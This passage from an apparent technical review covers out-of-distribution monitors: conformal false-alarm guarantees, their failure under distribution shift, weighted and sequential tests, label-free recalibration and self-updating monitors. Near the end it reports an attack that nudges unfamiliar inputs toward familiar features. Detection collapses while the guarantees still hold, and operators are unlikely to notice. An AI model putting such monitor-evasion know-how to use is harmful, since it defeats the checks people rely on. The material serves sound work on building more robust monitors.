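Giving more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new one brings a monitor closer to a separate guarantee for each kind of input. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, give the example of bicycle rentals, which peak at about 8:00 and 18:00, so a count has to be compared with others from the same time of day. The simplest p-value weighted this way has no guarantee for a finite calibration set. To restore the guarantee, they treat the p-value as a new score, compute it for the calibration inputs too, and rank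 the scores again. The restored guarantee still holds only on average over inputs. Local comparison also relies on fewer calibration inputs, which weakens the test.

### What a shift does to the rate

If the scores for familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution, a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms and a threshold of 2.326 gives 1%. The table shows what happens if the scores change but the thresholds stay fixed.

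| Familiar scores after the shift | Rate at the 5% threshold | Rate at the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 1% |
| Mean rises by 0.5 | 13% | 3.4% |
| Mean rises by 1 | 26% | 9.2% |
| Mean rises by 2 | 64% | 37% |
| Spread grows by half | 14% | 6.0% |
| Mean falls by 1 | 0.4% | 0.04% |

A shift increases the false-alarm rate by a larger factor when the target rate is stricter. If the monitor's scores are normally distributed and their mean rises by one standard deviation, a 5% rate grows about fivefold and a 1% rate about ninefold. Collecting more calibration inputs from before the shift doesn't help, because they only describe the old distribution more precisely.

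*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured such gaps on simulated robot arms. Two networks turned camera images and written instructions into movements, and monitors were used to predict when a run would fail. The monitors' thresholds came from validation runs and were meant to flag 5% of successful runs, but they had no conformal guarantee.

| Monitor | What it measures | Actual false-alarm rate |
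|---|---|---|
| SAFE-style | hidden activations of the network | 26.5% |
| Steps since progress, first robot network | time since the gripper last moved noticeably | 7.25% |
| Steps since progress, second robot network | the same | 7.04% |
| Sampling disagreement | spread of eight proposed actions | 2.3% |

The SAFE-style monitor, the only one that uses hidden activations, did far worse than the others. But its test was also the hardest, because the tasks were absent from its training and validation data, while the simpler monitors were tested on new runs of familiar tasks. The SAFE-style result is an average over three repetitions with only three new tasks each, so its exact value is uncertain.

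Even a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% would have been too high here. An alarm stopped the robot and restarted the task, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted a restart as ten times the cost of a typical successful run. On the two networks in the table, a detector that caught every failure could have a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3% before restarts raised the total cost. On a weakened network that failed more often, the SAFE-style monitor sometimes reduced the total cost.

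Familiar data can shift even between the training and test examples of a standard dataset. Balachandran tested a nearest-neighbour score in 96 combinations of network and data, covering images, text and documents. With a target false-alarm rate of 10% and a threshold calibrated on training examples, the monitor flagged 19.4% of familiar test examples. Calibrating on held-out test examples instead gave 10.0%. The spread of the features differed between training and test data, and correcting only the mean did not reduce the excess false alarms. Part of the excess may have arisen because the training examples were also used to scale the features and to train some of the networks, rather than from a shift in the data. Calibration data is held out from training to prevent this problem.

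*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied how classifiers for supply-chain records handled a larger shift, the pandemic. Each classifier returned a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, as the guarantee for an alarm threshold does. The calibration data came from February to July 2020 and the test data from later. Across eight tasks, the share of sets containing the right answer fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points, although all eight covered the same period. The largest drops occurred in models that relied heavily on a single feature, such as a transaction number whose values had changed, but one model with the same kind of dependence had almost no drop.

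### Weighting the calibration inputs

If the engineer knows how the familiar inputs have shifted, a weighted test can restore the guarantee. Each input gets the weight w(x) = q(x)/p₀(x), its probability density after the shift divided by its density before. The weighted p-value is

p(x) = (w(x) + the sum of w_i over calibration inputs with s_i ≥ s(x)) / (w(x) + the sum of all w_i)

In the earlier example, suppose that night images rise from 10% to 50% of the input. The unweighted monitor's false-alarm rate then rises from 5% to 17%. The correct weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a night image and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a day image. With these weights, the average rate is again at most 5%, provided that only the mix of day and night images has changed, not the appearance of either.

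The weighting makes the monitor less able to detect unusual inputs. With 90 day and 9 night images in the calibration set, the weights add up to 95. A new night image adds 5, so its p-value can't be lower than 5/100 = 0.05, however strange the image is. With 91 day and 8 night images, the minimum would be 0.052, and at α = 0.05 the monitor could never raise an alarm at night. The 99 weighted calibration inputs are equivalent to only about 36 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights).

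In *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) call this first problem resolution collapse. The standard remedy multiplies the new input's weight in the p-value's numerator by a random number between 0 and 1, which removes the minimum p-value and keeps the guarantee. But it also makes the alarm partly random. If the minimum was 0.20, an input stranger than every calibration input gets a random p-value between 0 and 0.20, so at α = 0.05 the monitor flags it only one time in four. Jin and Candès (2025) had already warned that weighted tests without randomness may detect little.

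Hennhöfer and Preisach instead fit a smooth curve to the weighted calibration scores and read the p-value from its tail. They report that this method finds anomalies where the standard weighted test finds none, and finds more than the randomised version. However, its guarantee is approximate rather than exact, and the approximation improves with more data.

The engineer doesn't know the density ratio and has to estimate it. A common method trains a classifier to tell calibration inputs from recent ones. If the two groups are equally large and the classifier gives an input a 75% probability of being recent, its weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The guarantee then depends on the classifier's accuracy. Extreme weights make the test unstable, so Hennhöfer and Preisach cut off the highest and lowest 5% of weights.

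This method suits an OOD monitor badly because the recent inputs may include the ones the monitor should catch. An animal that never appeared in the calibration set is easy to recognise as recent. If its estimated probability of being recent is 99%, its weight is 99. The weights of 99 calibration inputs also add up to roughly 99, so the animal's p-value can't fall below about 0.5. Capping extreme weights reduces this effect but makes the correction for the shift less accurate. Weighting fails completely for conditions missing from the calibration set, because no weights can make a set without night images represent the night.

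### Testing batches and streams

A monitor can also test for the shift itself by comparing a batch of recent inputs with the training data. In the normal example, at a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on a single input detects a rise of 1 in the mean only 26% of the time, while a test on the average score of nine independent inputs detects it 91% of the time. Detecting a rise of 0.1 with 90% probability takes about 860 independent inputs, or 86 seconds of video. In practice it takes more video, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

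SafeML, for example, stores the distribution of each feature for each class, collects recent inputs in a buffer, and measures the statistical distance between the two. If the distance is large, it can collect more inputs or hand over to a human. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) added a rule for the size of the buffer, based on the same kind of calculation as the one for the nine inputs. They set the alarm threshold from the distance between misclassified test inputs and a sample of the training data, so that an alarm corresponds to conditions in which the classifier tends to fail.

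Batch tests can't show whether an individual input is out of distribution, and one frame with an animal in it barely changes an average over a thousand ordinary frames. They also don't measure how much harm a shift does. In the supply-chain study, standard tests detected the shift in all eight tasks, including the one where performance fell by only 0.1 points. The strength of the test results had almost no relation to the size of the loss.

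Someone who reviews a whole batch may care more about the share of alarms that are false, known as the false discovery rate. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, a monitor that detects all of them at a 5% false-alarm rate produces about five false alarms for every correct one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share to α. It sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k inputs. With 99 calibration inputs, a batch of 100 and α = 0.10, the smallest possible p-value of 0.01 is low enough only if k is at least ten. The procedure therefore flags at least ten inputs or none, so it usually misses a lone anomaly. In *Full conformal novelty detection*, Lee, Popov and Ren (2026) reduce this problem by using all the familiar examples for both training and calibration. They also prove a version for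 shifted inputs, but the engineer has to know the shift.

Repeated testing adds false alarms. A batch test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every second raises 180 false alarms an hour on average. A sequential test avoids this by accumulating evidence. For example, the monitor can convert each p-value into 0.5/√p, which averages at most 1 for familiar inputs, multiply these numbers as they arrive, and raise an alarm when the product reaches 20. If every p-value is valid given all the earlier ones, the chance of ever raising an alarm on familiar inputs is at most 5%. Starting from a product of 1, two p-values of 0.01 in a row are enough to raise an alarm, since each multiplies the product by 5.

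Ranking each input among all the earlier ones gives p-values of the required kind. But the comparison set then includes inputs from the new conditions, so the monitor eventually treats those conditions as normal.

### Recalibrating without labels

The obvious step after a shift is to set a new threshold from recent inputs, but these are unlabelled and some may be unfamiliar. Balachandran proposes a method called CDC that needs only an upper limit on the unfamiliar share. Suppose at most 5% of recent inputs are unfamiliar and the target false-alarm rate is 10%. A threshold that flags 9.5% of recent inputs meets the target even if every alarm is false, because at least 95% of the inputs are familiar and 9.5% is a tenth of that. CDC also adds a margin for sampling error.

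On 1,695 test streams where the old threshold had a false-alarm rate of at least 12%, CDC's rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. In the median stream, its detection rate was 67% of an ideal threshold's. The tests used an estimate of the share of unfamiliar inputs, which is reliable only under a condition that nobody can check without labels. Replacing the estimate with a fixed upper limit on that share avoids the condition, but someone has to choose the limit.

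Balachandran also proves that some loss of detection is unavoidable, because two different situations can produce identical unlabelled scores. In one example, 10% of familiar inputs used to exceed a threshold, and 14.5% of all inputs now do. The familiar inputs may have shifted, so that 14.5% of them exceed it. Or they may be unchanged, but 5% of the stream now consists of unfamiliar inputs whose scores look exactly like those of the top 10% of familiar ones. A rule that keeps false alarms at 10% in the first situation can flag only 10 of every 14.5 inputs above the threshold, so it detects at most 69% of the unfamiliar inputs in the second. At a 1% target, the same calculation gives a limit of 17%. The limit doesn't apply to unfamiliar inputs that are easier to recognise, but without labels the engineer can't be sure which kind will arrive.

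### Monitors that update themselves

Some monitors also update the examples they compare inputs with. They add the most familiar-looking inputs to a bank of familiar examples, or the strangest ones to a bank of OOD examples. Since they have no labels to check these additions against, mistakes stay in the bank and affect later decisions.

Let ρ be the share of the OOD bank that is actually familiar. Balachandran found that the share of familiar inputs among new additions is linear in ρ, given by a + bρ. The bank settles when this share equals ρ, at ρ = a/(1 − b). With the overall estimates a = 0.048 and b = 0.947, this is 91%, and the measured share was above 90% in streams where unfamiliar inputs were few and arrived in bursts. The bank is worst when unfamiliar inputs are rare because these monitors add a fixed fraction of every batch, so a batch with no unfamiliar inputs still contributes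 its strangest familiar ones. In such streams, updating lowered the AUROC by 0.163 on average, and by 0.114 in a repetition with new random seeds.

WARDEN, the proposed repair, compares each candidate for the OOD bank with a fixed reserve of familiar inputs, not with the bank itself. In its standard setting, it adds a candidate only if the p-value is at most 0.006. This limits the rate of wrong additions regardless of what the bank already contains. The same reserve is used to guarantee the false-alarm rate. Both proofs assume that new familiar inputs are exchangeable with the reserve. The tests satisfied this assumption by drawing the reserve from current data, so they don't show that WARDEN withstands a shift. The cleaner bank also brought no real benefit, since WARDEN detected 62.6% of unfamiliar inputs with it and 62.3% without it.

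Balachandran then attacked WARDEN by moving the features of every unfamiliar input part of the way towards the nearest familiar example in the reserve. The false-alarm target was 10%.

| Fraction of the way moved | Average false-alarm rate | Detection rate | Largest familiar share of WARDEN's bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 0.615 | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 0.216 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.041 | 0% |
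| 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.004 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 0.004 | 0% |

The certificates held at every attack strength, but the detection rate fell from 0.615 to 0.004. WARDEN then flagged disguised inputs less than a tenth as often as familiar ones, so raising alarms at random would have worked better. Without an attack, one stream had a false-alarm rate of 11.2%, which doesn't contradict a guarantee about averages.

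The two results are compatible because the guarantee involves only the scores of familiar inputs, and the attacker changed only the unfamiliar ones. In the example with normally distributed scores, the threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms however the unfamiliar inputs score. If unfamiliar inputs score 3 on average with the same spread, the monitor detects 91% of them. If their average is 0, it detects 5%, and if it is −1, it detects 0.4%. A robust box monitor that rarely warns about anything also misses unfamiliar inputs, but because its accepted region is too large.

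The attack changed feature vectors directly, and Balachandran did not test whether real images can produce the changed vectors. Borji's altered photographs suggest that some can, because they kept a small Mahalanobis distance even though people could hardly recognise them. An operator would be unlikely to notice such an attack from the alarms alone, because it only makes them less frequent.
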